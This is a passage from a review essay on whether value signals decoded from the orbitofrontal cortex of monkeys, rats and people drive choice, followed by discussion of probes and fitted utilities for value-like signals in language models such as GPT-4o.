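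Economists have argued about the same question for decades. In 1953 Milton Friedman compared people making economic choices to an expert billiards player, who makes shots as if he understood the geometry, whether or not he does. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer went further in *The case for mindless economics* (2008), arguing that a utility function only summarises choices, so no discovery about the brain could show that it is right or wrong. The relativity problem does not arise on this view, because there is no underlying quantity to measure. Most neuroeconomists, by contrast, have assumed that brains do compute the quantities in economic models.

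Douglas Bernheim, an economist who later co-wrote the snack experiment with Smith, took a position between these two. He thought many of neuroeconomists' claims for their field were too strong, but he rejected the view that brain data are irrelevant to economics in principle. The snack experiment shows how they could be relevant. It used brain activity to predict choices that people had not yet made, so even an economist who cares only about choices could judge it by its 61% accuracy, whether or not the decoder was reading value. That distinction matters more for predicting what a chooser would do in unfamiliar conditions, where a signal that only accompanies value may stop doing so.

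### Signals that depend on the comparison

Many signals in the OFC and nearby areas depend on what else is on offer. Hayden and Niv think relative preference explains Tremblay and Schultz's recordings better than range adaptation does. A relative preference is the result of a comparison, so if they are right, these cells reflect a stage after the values have been compared, and researchers would still have to find where those values came from.

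Experiments that present the options one at a time, some of them from Hayden's own laboratory, should separate valuing from comparing. Activity in several prefrontal areas correlated with the value of the first option. When the second option appeared, the response followed the difference between the two values. Even the response to the first option contained information about how likely the animal was to choose it. Someone decoding these signals could predict choices but would learn less about what each option was worth to the animal.

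### Which item is it?

A decoder can also seem to read value when it is reading the identity of the option. Hayden and Niv note that experiments often use only a few options, and that some OFC cells fire more as value rises, some fire less, and many do neither. Random responses to the identity of each option would produce the same mixture. If a cell responds to three options at three unrelated rates, those rates can come in six orders, two of which rise or fall steadily with value, so a third of such cells would look like value cells by chance. With four options the share is 2 in 24, or about 8%, and with six it is below 0.3%.

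In Rich and Wallis's experiment, the decoded signal switched between two options as monkeys deliberated. The experiment used only eight pictures, two for each of four amounts of reward, so the classifier could have learned which pictures belonged to which group rather than their value. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's experiments guard against this problem better because they used many amounts of juice, and a cell that identified only the type of juice would respond the same way to one drop and to ten.

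The OFC carries information about identity. Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2013) separated the identity of a reward from its value, and Hayden and Niv cite them for finding that OFC activity correlated with identity rather than value. *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Expectation-Guided Decision-Making*, a review of work with food odours, describes a more mixed result. The researchers chose a sweet and a savoury odour that each participant liked equally, and made a weaker, less pleasant version of each. Participants saw symbols that predicted the four odours. Patterns of activity in the lateral OFC distinguished sweet from savoury, while patterns in the medial OFC followed pleasantness whichever odour was coming. Whether a decoder tracks identity or value could therefore depend on which part of the OFC it reads.

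Witkowski, Henein and colleagues (2026) report in *Identity-specific reward expectations in orbitofrontal cortex guide goal-directed choices* that cues for distinct types of reward also evoke expectations of those particular rewards in the human lateral OFC. They observe that economic theories of the brain often neglect which reward a person is after. The finding is unsurprising, since someone choosing between pizza and pasta must tell the dishes apart.

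How an animal learned about a reward can also affect how OFC cells respond. *Reactivation of associative structure specific outcome responses during prospective evaluation* (2017) compared offers that monkeys knew from a description with offers they knew from experience. OFC cells' responses to the two kinds of offer were unrelated, even though the offers predicted the same rewards. If these cells encoded only the value of the expected reward, the responses should have been similar.

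### Attention, confidence and salience

Valuable things attract attention, raise arousal and make an animal move faster. Each of these changes brain activity, and Hayden and Niv point out that experimenters can't fully control some of them, such as shifts of attention without eye movements. Attention also affects choice, because people are more likely to choose an item when something makes them look at it longer. A signal for attention could therefore predict choices without being a signal for value.

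Confidence can also be mistaken for value. People are usually more confident when one option is much better than the other, and in those cases the better option tends to be worth more. If the values of two options vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the value of the better one has a correlation of 0.5 with the gap between them. A region that tracked only confidence would then seem to track the value of the chosen option. In 2015, Pessiglione, Daunizeau and colleagues reported that vmPFC activity rose with people's confidence in their ratings as well as with the ratings themselves.

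Experimenters need bad options as well as good ones to separate value from salience. Roesch and Olson (2004) varied both the reward monkeys received for success and the penalty for failure. Cells in the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, were more active when either was large, as expected of a motivation signal. Cells in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) responded to larger rewards and larger penalties in opposite ways, which fits value much better.

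A recent study of smell suggests the opposite. In *Separable and integrated pleasantness coding for appetitive and aversive odors*, Sagar, Zelano and Kahnt (2026) reanalysed about 18 hours of brain scans from each of three people who smelled and rated 160 odours. They trained a decoder to predict how pleasant the pleasant odours were and tested it on the unpleasant ones, then did the reverse. If a brain region represents pleasantness on a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant, a decoder trained on one half should also work on the other.

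If the region tracks salience, a decoder trained on pleasant odours should rank unpleasant ones backwards. Suppose the signal is 0.2 for a mildly nice odour and 0.9 for a wonderful one. The decoder learns that a stronger signal means a more pleasant odour. A mildly nasty odour also gives 0.2 and a revolting one 0.9, so the decoder ranks the revolting odour as more pleasant.

In the OFC, the correlation between predicted and actual pleasantness was negative (−0.068, averaged over both directions of training), which Sagar and colleagues interpret as a shared code for salience. In the vmPFC the correlation was −0.034, not significantly different from chance. No region had a significantly positive correlation, so they found no shared code for pleasantness.

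The effect is very small. A correlation of −0.068 accounts for less than 0.5% of the variation in ratings, whereas decoders trained and tested on the same kind of odour reached correlations of about 0.2 in the OFC. The significance test also treated about 2,200 trials as independent, although each odour appeared about 27 times per person. Nor can the test show whether the result would hold for anyone but these three people. Sagar and colleagues note that studies of decisions have found overlapping codes for good and bad outcomes in the ventral prefrontal cortex, and they suggest that smell may be unusual.

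### Seventy analyses of one dataset

These disputes assume that researchers can agree on whether a region's activity follows value at all. *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2020) reports the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study (NARPS), which tested this assumption by giving 70 research teams the same scans of 108 people. Each person had accepted or rejected gambles with a possible gain and a possible loss. The teams had up to 100 days to analyse the data with their usual methods and answer yes or no to nine hypotheses about whether activity in the vmPFC, the ventral striatum and the amygdala changed with the size of the gains or losses.

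No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For the hypothesis that activity in the vmPFC falls as the possible loss grows, 84% of teams reported a significant effect in one of the two groups of participants. For three hypotheses, all about the amygdala, about 6% did. For the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50%.

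Although the teams gave different answers, before applying a threshold for significance most had similar maps of how strongly each part of the brain responded. A pooled analysis of these maps supported three of the five hypotheses that had split the teams, including one that almost four in five teams had rejected. Many of the teams that reported no effect probably missed a weak one, so one team's failure to find a value signal in the vmPFC does not show that there is none.

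Some teams got the direction of the effect wrong. On two hypotheses about gains, seven teams had maps that were nearly the reverse of the majority's. Four of them used models that did not properly separate the effect of the gain's size from the general effect of doing the task. Areas that respond to value tend to become less active during a task, so the mistake made a positive response look negative.

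Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also set up two markets in which researchers traded on how many teams would report each effect. Overall, both the researchers who had analysed the data and those who had not expected more positive results than the teams reported. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend that several teams analyse the same complex dataset in different ways. This would help to show whether activity rises with value, but not whether it represents value, because all the teams would be analysing data in which value is mixed with confidence or arousal.

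### Adding two rewards

Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If cells encode value on a common scale, their response to two offers of 0.1 millilitres of juice together should resemble their response to one offer of 0.2 millilitres. The combination must be new to the animal, because otherwise the animal could have learned to associate it with the larger amount. The response should also stay the same if something other than reward, such as repeated exposure, changes the animal's preferences. A signal for identity, attention or a planned movement would be unlikely to pass. In 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had run this test.

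Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025), in *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, came closer. On each of three days, fourteen people bid for 20 food items and consumer goods, and then for all 210 possible pairs, including two of the same item, in the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak auction described earlier. In the scanner, they chose between money and either a single item or a pair. The amount of money was the person's median bid for single items when the alternative was an item, and their median bid for pairs when it was a pair.

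People bid less for a pair of items than the sum of their bids for the two items. The average bid was $3.34 for one food item and $5.96 for two, about 11% below the sum. For other goods, the averages were $3.30 and $4.92, about a quarter below. Assuming that values add would therefore give the wrong prediction for the brain's response. With mixed goods, the fair comparison is between a pair and a single item that the person values equally.

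Cross and colleagues trained decoders on scans of single items and tested them on pairs. The decoders predicted the value of the pairs better than chance in the vmPFC and several parts of the OFC. This is good evidence against a pure identity code, because the decoders had to handle combinations that were not in their training data. Decoders trained on pairs did not significantly predict the value of single items in those areas, although they did in several other parts of the prefrontal cortex.

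However, the study does not meet Hayden and Niv's test. Participants had seen and priced each pair before they entered the scanner, so the pairs were not new. The researchers scored the decoders by correlation, which measures whether predictions rise and fall with value but ignores their scale. When Cross and colleagues examined the scale, they found that activity in the vmPFC, the medial OFC and an area higher up in the prefrontal cortex responded less steeply to the value of pairs than to the value of single items. A pair worth $4 and an item worth $4 therefore produced different signals, which a strict common currency would not allow.

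Pairs and single items appeared in random order, so this rescaling had to happen from one trial to the next, faster than the full adaptation in monkeys. Cross and colleagues tested whether the brain was simply subtracting the sum of money on offer, but a signal rescaled separately for pairs and single items explained vmPFC activity better. They conclude that the same areas encode the value of both items and pairs in a general way, on a scale that depends on context. They did not test whether the signal would persist if preferences changed while rewards stayed the same.

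The bundle recordings by Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz are closer in one respect, because the OFC signals combined two juices into a single number. But the researchers checked that number against the monkeys' choices, so the results don't resolve the relativity problem.

### Padoa-Schioppa's defence

Padoa-Schioppa has a less demanding standard than Hayden and Niv. In *Neurobiology of economic choice* (2011), he calls a representation of value abstract if it does not depend on where the offers appear or which movement the animal makes to get one, and if it reflects everything that affects the value of the good, such as its quantity, probability and delay. In his good-based model, the brain assigns values to goods, compares the goods, and only then plans the movement.

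Some of the objections do not apply to the cells he describes. The cells keep their response when the juices swap sides, so they are not encoding an action. An offer value cell for juice B also fires at the same rate whether the alternative is one drop of juice A or three. If the cell were tracking arousal, the larger offer of A should raise its activity too.

Neural activity also matches behaviour more specifically than a general correlation would require. In Padoa-Schioppa's example, the exchange rate between the two juices estimated from the neurons was close to the one estimated from the monkey's choices, although the calculation doesn't guarantee that they agree. An attention signal might track both juices, but to explain this match it would have to weight them at the monkey's own exchange rate.

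Chosen value cells put both juices on one scale, as a common currency should, but they track the value of the juice the monkey is about to receive. Arousal, confidence and eagerness would track it too, and the monkey may already have chosen by the time these cells respond. Offer value cells are better candidates for the inputs to a choice and are harder to explain as arousal. But each one tracks the value of only one juice and adapts to that juice's range of values, so the cells for juice A and the cells for juice B don't necessarily share a scale.

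The disagreement is therefore partly about definitions. By Hayden and Niv's standard, the firing of these cells is not value, because it depends on the context and is not on the same scale for every good. By Padoa-Schioppa's standard it is, because it reflects what the monkey wants and not where the juice is or how to get it. They also disagree about whether the brain uses these signals to choose. More recordings of the same kind can't settle that, so researchers have to alter the activity and see whether the choices change.

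## Does the brain use these signals when it chooses?

A value signal can predict choices without helping to make them, because the brain also uses value for other purposes. *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices* (Bhandari, 2020) quotes Padoa-Schioppa as saying that value signals can guide learning, emotion, attention and movement as well as choice. Suppose a brain uses its running estimate of how good each option has been only to judge whether the next reward is better or worse than expected. A decoder could still predict the animal's choices from that estimate.

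Stimulating an area with electric current shows whether it can influence a choice, and silencing or destroying its cells shows whether the animal can choose normally without them. Both results can be right even when they seem to conflict, since extra spikes in an area might sway a choice that the animal could have made equally well without that area. Silencing may also have no effect because the light or drug reached too few cells, or a large effect because it disrupts other areas that depend on the silenced one.

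### Adding value with a current

The stimulation experiments are modelled on older work on V5, the visual area that specialises in motion. V5 cells that prefer the same direction of motion lie close together, so a weak current applied to one cluster biases a monkey's judgement towards that direction. In the OFC, cells for juice A and cells for juice B are intermingled, so any current raises the activity of both and might be expected to leave the choice unchanged.

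Shi (2021), in *Causal Function and Bias Correlation of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in Economic Choices*, describes how Ballesta, Conen, Padoa-Schioppa and Shi got round this problem by using range adaptation. Because offer value cells rescale to the range of offers, each extra spike stands for more value when the range is wide. With Δ for the span of a cell's firing rates and ΔV for the range of values, as before, an increase in firing of δr is equivalent to an increase in value of

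δV = δr × ΔV / Δ

Suppose the cells' rates span 20 spikes a second, the offers of juice A range from 0 to 10 units of value and those of juice B from 0 to 5. A current that adds 2 spikes a second to every cell adds 1 unit to the value of A but only 0.5 to the value of B. A monkey that was indifferent between the two should now choose A. If B's range is wider instead, the same current should favour B.

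This prediction depends on the downstream correction for adaptation that Rustichini and colleagues inferred. The correction gives more weight to the signal for the juice with the wider range, so it gives more weight to the artificial spikes too. The prediction also requires that more cells fire faster as value rises than fire slower, because otherwise the effects of the extra spikes would cancel out.

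The researchers tested it in two monkeys by delivering a current of 50 microamps for one second while both offers were on the screen, on randomly selected trials. In one monkey, the correlation between the shift in choices and the difference in ranges was 0.53 over 35 sessions. Over all 96 sessions from both monkeys, it was at least 0.34. A correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation between sessions, but the effect was in the direction the researchers had predicted.

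The bias does not seem to come from the current confusing the monkeys and making them fall back on the juice they usually took. That explanation was plausible because they tended to take juice A more often in sessions where its range was wider, but the bias remained in a subset of 31 sessions in which the difference in ranges was unrelated to how often the monkey took A. In 33 pairs of back-to-back sessions with the same juices and electrode position, changing only the ranges usually shifted the bias as predicted. Arousal or distraction would not easily produce this pattern, so the experiment is the best evidence that the value code in the OFC can affect choices.

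### Disrupting value with a current

In the other experiment, the monkeys saw the two offers one after the other, and the researchers delivered a current of at least 100 µA during one of them. Stimulation during either offer biased choices towards the other. Stimulation during the second offer also made choices noisier, meaning that they depended less sharply on the amounts of juice. In Shi's interpretation, the current disrupted the valuation of whichever offer was on the screen and, during the second offer, the comparison as well.

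Shi describes another possible, less disruptive cause of the bias. Cells for the juice on the screen are already firing fast, and a given current adds fewer spikes to a cell the faster it fires. The current would therefore boost the cells for the absent juice more, and bias the monkey towards that juice. Either way, activity in or near the OFC affected the choice.

A strong current can also spread to nerve fibres that pass near the electrode on their way between other areas. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, reduced this risk by using only 5 to 15 µA. Stimulation during the second offer (42 sessions) made the monkeys' choices noisier without biasing them, while stimulation during the first offer (49 sessions) did not make them noisier. The current did not raise the error rate, slow the monkeys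 down or make them repeat earlier choices more often.

| Current | Timing | Effect on choices | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 µA | During the second offer | Noisier | The current disturbs the comparison |
| 50 µA | While both offers are on the screen | Bias towards the juice with the wider range | Extra spikes act as extra value |
| 100 µA or more | During the first offer | Bias towards the second offer | The current disrupts valuation of the first offer |
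| 100 µA or more | During the second offer | Noisier, with a bias towards the first offer | The current disrupts valuation of the second offer and the comparison |

Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the OFC helps compare values, because the monkey could make the comparison only once it had seen both offers. But the current might instead have disturbed the monkey's memory of the first offer while the second was on the screen. Oddly, choices became noisier at 5 to 15 µA and at 125 µA but not at 25 or 50 µA. Ballesta and colleagues speculate that the weakest current mainly excites inhibitory cells and upsets a balance that the comparison depends on. They proposed this after seeing the result, and accept that other areas may also compare values.

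### Rats that choose without the OFC

Silencing the OFC has given conflicting results, even in similar tasks. Kuwabara and colleagues silenced the equivalent area in seven mice during the juice task by using light to excite its inhibitory cells. The exchange rate between the juices shifted erratically from session to session, and choices became noisier in every mouse. The same light had no effect on three mice without the light-sensitive protein. Ballesta and colleagues say that the mice fell back on habits such as repeating their last choice or always licking on one side.

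Geoffrey Schoenbaum's laboratory at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse found the opposite in rats. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, 2018), six rats chose between different numbers of flavoured food pellets by touching one of two screens. The task gave each rat an indifference point for each pair of flavours, as the juice task does for monkeys. When the researchers silenced the medial OFC from before the offer appeared until the rat touched a screen, the average indifference point moved by 0.3%. The test would have detected a shift of about 10%. Choices did not become noisier either.

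The silencing did work, because it disrupted the same rats' behavior in another task already known to depend on the medial OFC. The laboratory had earlier silenced the lateral OFC, which also had no effect on the pellet task. That silencing was strong enough to disrupt the rats' ability to adjust their responses when a food lost its appeal.

Miller and colleagues asked what the value signals in rat OFC are for, using a task that separates the values a rat learns from the values it chooses between. The rat first enters one of two choice ports. One makes the left outcome port light up 80% of the time and the right one 20% of the time, and the other does the reverse. The rat then enters the lit port, where it may receive water. At any time, one outcome port gives water on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swap without warning.

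The rat therefore learns the values of the outcome ports but chooses between the choice ports. In the model that best fits the rats' behaviour, the value of a choice port *c* is

Q(c) = Σ P(o | c) × V(o)

where V(o) is the learned value of outcome port *o*, P(o | c) is the probability that *c* leads to it, and the sum runs over both outcome ports. If the outcome ports are worth 0.8 and 0.2, the choice ports are worth 0.68 and 0.32.

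Miller and colleagues recorded 477 single cells and small clusters of cells in the OFC of six rats. The value of the outcome port affected the firing of 36% of them, the value of the port the rat had chosen affected 13%, and the difference in value between the two choice ports affected 7%. In nine other rats, the researchers silenced the OFC either around the time of the outcome or between the end of the reward and the next choice. Silencing around the outcome made the next choice depend less on earlier trials, while silencing before the choice had no detectable effect.

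When the OFC was silenced, the latest outcome kept its influence on the rats' choices but the two before it lost some of theirs, which fits a role in learning. After each trial, the model mixes the old value of the outcome port with the new result. Suppose the new value is 0.6 times the old one plus 0.4 times the latest reward. The latest reward then has a weight of 0.4 and the one before it has 0.24. If silencing the OFC halves the contribution of the old value, from 0.6 to 0.3, the latest reward keeps its weight but the previous one falls to 0.12. If silencing instead weakened the influence of value on the choice itself, both weights would fall.

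This result may not extend to choices between different goods. The only reward was a drop of water of fixed size, so the rats never had to weigh one kind of reward against another, which is what offer value cells are supposed to make possible.

### Damage in people and monkeys

Permanent damage to a brain area might show whether choices depend on it, but the results are hard to interpret. Miller and colleagues describe studies in which people and macaques learned by trial and error which of three options gave the best rewards. Those with OFC damage had trouble crediting a reward to the choice that had earned it, while those with vmPFC damage had trouble deciding. These results fit the view that the OFC supports learning, and suggest that the vmPFC matters more for the choice itself. But the damage had also cut nerve fibres running between other areas. When researchers used a toxin that kills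 cells but spares these fibres, damage covering both the OFC and the vmPFC impaired neither ability. Damage to the neighbouring ventrolateral prefrontal cortex did impair the ability to credit rewards to choices.

*Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior* places the region that matters for crediting rewards to the choices that earned them on the outer border of the OFC, not in the central part where Ballesta and colleagues applied current. When researchers damage this border region or disrupt it with ultrasound, monkeys tend to repeat any choice they made while rewards were plentiful, even if that choice did not earn them. The OFC may therefore contain several areas with different functions, so a conclusion about one may not hold for another a few millimetres away.

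### Why the results conflict

A difference between species is one obvious explanation. Kuwabara and colleagues considered whether rodents and primates choose in different ways, but their mice behaved more like the monkeys than like the rats. Rats might differ from mice, or the method might matter. Kuwabara and colleagues excited inhibitory cells, which often shuts an area down more completely than inhibiting its cells directly, as Gardner and colleagues did. But the silencing in Gardner and colleagues' rats was strong enough to change other behaviour.

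Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, argue that an animal needs the OFC when it has to work out a value from its knowledge of the task, but not when it has already learned that value from direct experience. Their main evidence comes from the pellet task. In well-trained rats, silencing the lateral OFC left established choices intact. Feeding the rats one kind of pellet before a session normally changed their choices depending on how much they liked that pellet, but silencing the lateral OFC removed this relationship. Rats with a silenced OFC also took longer to settle on a preference between two familiar pellets they had never been offered together.

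The same distinction may apply in monkeys. *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection* describes five monkeys that ate their fill of one food and then chose between images that led to different foods. Normally they switched to images for the food they still wanted. The researchers inactivated either area 13 or area 11 of the OFC, either before or after the meal, and the effect varied markedly between these conditions. As the title suggests, one part of the OFC may update values while another uses them to select a goal.

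But this account does not fit every result. The monkeys in the stimulation experiments had practised extensively, yet the current still biased their choices. Zhou and colleagues point out that stimulation overactivates the OFC artificially, so it may reveal an influence the area does not normally have. Panayi and Killcross (2018), in *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex*, found that damage to the lateral OFC disrupted rats' ability to adjust their response to a cue for a food that had lost its value, but not their ability to adjust an action they had learned to perform for the food. Both adjustments seem to require an updated value, so this need cannot fully explain when the lateral OFC is necessary.

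Gardner and colleagues suggest that several circuits can support economic choice in parallel. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* lists value signals in the medial prefrontal cortex, part of the striatum and part of the thalamus, and notes that interfering with any of these areas also influences decisions. Parallel circuits would explain why a current in the OFC can bias choices even though choices persist when the OFC is silenced. Suppose a choice depends on the average of two areas' estimates of the difference in value. Raising one estimate shifts the average, but if one area is silenced, the choice can still depend on the other's estimate.

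In this simple model, silencing the OFC should still make choices noisier. If the two estimates have equal and independent noise, a chooser relying on one of them instead of their average will be noisier by a factor of √2, or about 41%. In Gardner and colleagues' rats, the measure of noise changed by about 1%, with a confidence interval extending about 9% either way. If there was a second circuit, it must have shared most of its noise with the OFC, or the OFC must have contributed little to these practised choices.

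Miller and colleagues suggest that the OFC might always do the same job but at different times. It might help update an animal's strategy, which happens between trials in their task and during deliberation when an animal chooses between juices. Researchers would call the first case learning and the second choosing.

### A map of the task

Zhou and colleagues propose that the main function of the OFC is to represent the structure of a task, including which situation the animal is in and what leads to what. Value is one part of this representation. Their proposal would explain why so many OFC cells respond to things other than value, and why the code for value changes with the state of the task.

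Some of their evidence comes from tasks in which value cannot explain the signal. In one experiment, people saw a face and a house superimposed and judged whether one of them was young or old, switching to the other category after each change of age. They had to remember the previous trial to follow this rule, so the task had 16 states that the current picture alone could not identify. The researchers could decode these states from the OFC. In another experiment, rats smelled two alternating sequences of odours, and the chance of reward at each position was the same in both. OFC cells distinguished the sequences even at positions where the odours were identical.

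Decoding the state of a task, like decoding value, does not show that the brain uses the signal. Interventions provide better evidence. Rats normally learn about a new cue if it signals a different kind of food, even when the new food is worth no more than the old one, and this learning requires the OFC. Rats also need the OFC to learn that two neutral cues go together and to use that link later, when one of them comes to predict a reward. If the OFC only computed value, silencing it should not affect learning that does not depend on a difference in value.

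The map account has difficulties too. In Miller and colleagues' task, the most useful hidden fact is which outcome port is currently better. The difference in value between the choice ports follows this fact closely, so a narrow version of the account predicts that the OFC should represent that difference throughout the trial. Miller and colleagues found only a weak, brief signal of it, though they note that beliefs about such facts may be represented in more medial areas than the ones they recorded. Even if the map account is right, the OFC could still play a role in choice. If value is part of the map, extra activity in the OFC could raise the value of a juice and bias a monkey towards it, so the monkey experiments fit both theories.

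### An accurate signal off the path to choice

Someone could predict the next choice of one of Miller and colleagues' rats by decoding outcome values from its OFC, because the better choice port is the one that usually leads to the better outcome port. If an experimenter reversed the links between choice ports and outcome ports, the rat would reverse its choices once it had learned the new links, even though the outcome values had not changed. The decoder would still read those values correctly, but predictions based on the old links would usually be wrong.

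A signal that does not affect choice is also a poor target for correction. Suppose an observer decoded a well-trained rat's preference between two kinds of pellet from its lateral orbitofrontal cortex, decided that the preference was a mistake and silenced the area. The rat would probably go on choosing as before. If the rat had just eaten its fill of one kind of pellet, the same silencing would change its choices. Whether a signal affects choice can therefore depend on the context, so an intervention in one context may not show what would happen in another.

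Even the monkey experiments did not manipulate a decoded value directly. A current excites cells near the electrode, both those that normally fire faster as value rises and those that fire slower. A closer test would move the population's activity along the value axis, by increasing the firing of the first kind and decreasing the firing of the second, and check whether choices shift by as much as the decoder predicts. An electrode cannot do this because the two kinds of cell are intermingled.

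## What value-like signals have been read from artificial networks?

A probe learns to predict the labels it is trained on. Researchers have trained probes on a model's own choices, whether its answers were correct, human raters' opinions and words in the prompt, and have described the results as value, reward, preference or pain. Of these labels, only the model's own choices measure subjective value for the model in the way that the juice task measures it for a monkey. Experimenters can also push an artificial network's activity in any direction, which an electrode cannot do in a brain, but this does not settle what a probe has read.

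### Utilities fitted to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models a task similar to the juice task. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they always averaged over both orders of the options. They fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a variance as well as an average score, so choices about some outcomes can be less predictable than choices about others.

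The more capable a model was, as measured by a test of general knowledge, the better a single ranking described its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four sets of outcomes. The fitted scores predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst of the 28 combinations.

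Coherence alone does not show that a model values anything. A model that always picked the longer text would never choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, but its fitted "utilities" would just be text lengths. Two checks by Mazeika and colleagues count against such trivial explanations. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, ranked outcomes similarly when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages or changed the labels on the options. The largest models also picked the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time when they answered in their own words, for example when asked which painting they would save from a burning museum.

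Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict an outcome's score from a model's activations as it read that outcome alone. The probes improved with model size, and in large models they predicted choices almost as well as the fitted scores did. The researchers conclude that the models represent utility internally and compare this with a 2014 finding by Stauffer, Lak and Schultz that dopamine neurons reflect the utility of extra reward.

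The fitted scores set an upper limit on the probe's performance, but comparing the probe with a baseline is more informative. Even if a network represented only what a text was about, a probe could learn which subjects the model tends to choose, just as a decoder could compute a juice's value from separate signals for sweetness and amount. Probes do better on larger models, which could be because those models represent text in more detail or because they choose more consistently. Gilg and colleagues therefore compared their preference vector with a probe on a separate text encoder, and also used the vector for steering.

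Mazeika and colleagues intervened by fine-tuning a small Llama model rather than changing its activations. They trained it on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. They split the training and test data by question, but the 12,746 questions covered only 373 outcomes, so each outcome appeared in about 68 of them. The test therefore mostly paired outcomes that the model had already seen in training, the same arrangement that misled Smith and colleagues in the snack experiment. Even a perfect score would show only that training can change the model's choices, not that the quantity the probes read drives them.

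### Ten lives for one

The most disturbing results in *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of *N* lives:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Researchers used GPT-4o's choices to estimate how it valued lives in different countries, and the estimates implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

A rate like this can come from very different patterns of choice. If *a* is the same for both countries, the rate is exp(Δb / a), where Δb is the difference between their values of *b*. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry curve, a model with *a* = 1 and an exchange rate of ten to one chooses one Japanese life over one American life 91% of the time, and two lives over one in the same country 67% of the time. With *a* = 0.2 and the same exchange rate, it chooses the Japanese life only 61% of the time and two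 lives over one only 53% of the time. The second model has only a slight preference between countries, but its exchange rate is still large because it is nearly indifferent to how many people live.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the preference came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in every pair of 11 countries, in both orders, on either a four-point or a five-point scale. On the four-point scale, GPT-4o had to favor one country in each pair, and its answers produced a ranking, as in the original study. The five-point scale added a neutral answer, which GPT-4o chose for every pair, so all the countries received the same score. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of fitting exchange rates, so they reproduced the general finding of unequal preferences but not the ten-to-one figure.

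They conclude that a model largely constructs its preferences in response to the question, much as Lichtenstein and Slovic argued about people. Their surveys of five models also support this. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often changed the results by more than the typical difference between countries' populations. They do not claim that such evaluations are always invalid, and they accept that preferences may be stable in narrow cases.

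The two teams' results on stability conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues compared rankings by correlation, which is high if a model consistently ranks very different outcomes far apart, such as an asteroid impact far below a kayak. The correlation can stay high even if outcomes of nearly equal worth, such as lives in different countries, swap places whenever the wording changes.

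*Utility Engineering* also partly answers the objection about forced choice. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever option came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging over both orders turns either habit into a 50–50 split, which the fitted model treats as indifference. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted scores predicted held-out choices better with this averaging. So if GPT-4o were indifferent between nationalities and fell back on a letter, its exchange rates should have been close to one. Mazeika also told a critic in an online discussion that repeated runs gave nearly identical exchange rates, but this shows only that the model answers the same question consistently.

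Both results would make sense if GPT-4o had a weak preference. A model that leans 61% towards one option could reasonably answer "no preference" when allowed to, and its forced choices could still imply a tenfold exchange rate. The neutral answer may also hide a preference that the model's choices reveal, and Mazeika and colleagues say that a model asked outright may deny favouring any country. *Mind the Gap* (2026) studies the difference between stated and revealed preferences. It adds "Equal Preference" and "Depends" to the possible answers and compares the values a model states with its choices in moral dilemmas. Its analysis leaves out neutral answers, so it would not count GPT-4o's answers about countries.

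A better test would be whether the preference affects what a model does when nobody asks about it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its fitted rankings in broadly similar behavioural experiments and, according to its subtitle, found a "utility-behavior gap".

### Expecting to succeed

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* uses "value" to mean the probability that a model will reach the correct answer. The researchers had models solve problems, mostly in mathematics, and trained a small nonlinear probe to predict from the activations whether the final answer would be right. They call the probe's most heavily weighted inputs "value neurons", after the cells in the brain. They also describe "dopamine neurons", which track how much each paragraph of the model's reasoning changes its chance of success. If a paragraph raises that chance from 30% to 80%, the signal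 is +0.5, and if a mistake then lowers it to 20%, the signal is −0.6.

The probe did about as well after the researchers removed more than 99% of its inputs, keeping only those with the largest weights. A few neurons are therefore enough, but the removed neurons may carry the same information. Predictions made before a model began its answer were only moderately accurate.

The researchers then set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time and tested a model on mathematics problems. Its average accuracy fell from 75.2% to 20.3%. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons left it at 74.6%, and the most damaging of the other comparison sets left it at 65.8%. Accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed by less than four points, so the researchers suggest that the neurons may be specific to reward.

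The damage could instead come from answer length, because a solution to a mathematics problem is much longer than a remembered fact and gives small errors more opportunity to accumulate. The researchers call their causal evidence preliminary and note that the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Removing those neurons might disrupt any long answer.

Even if the neurons track expected success, they correspond to the critic in an actor–critic system, not to a preference between options. A model might be almost certain it could write a convincing phishing email and still refuse. A probe for expected success would give this task a high score, while scores fitted to the model's choices would put it near the bottom.

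### Good and bad in general

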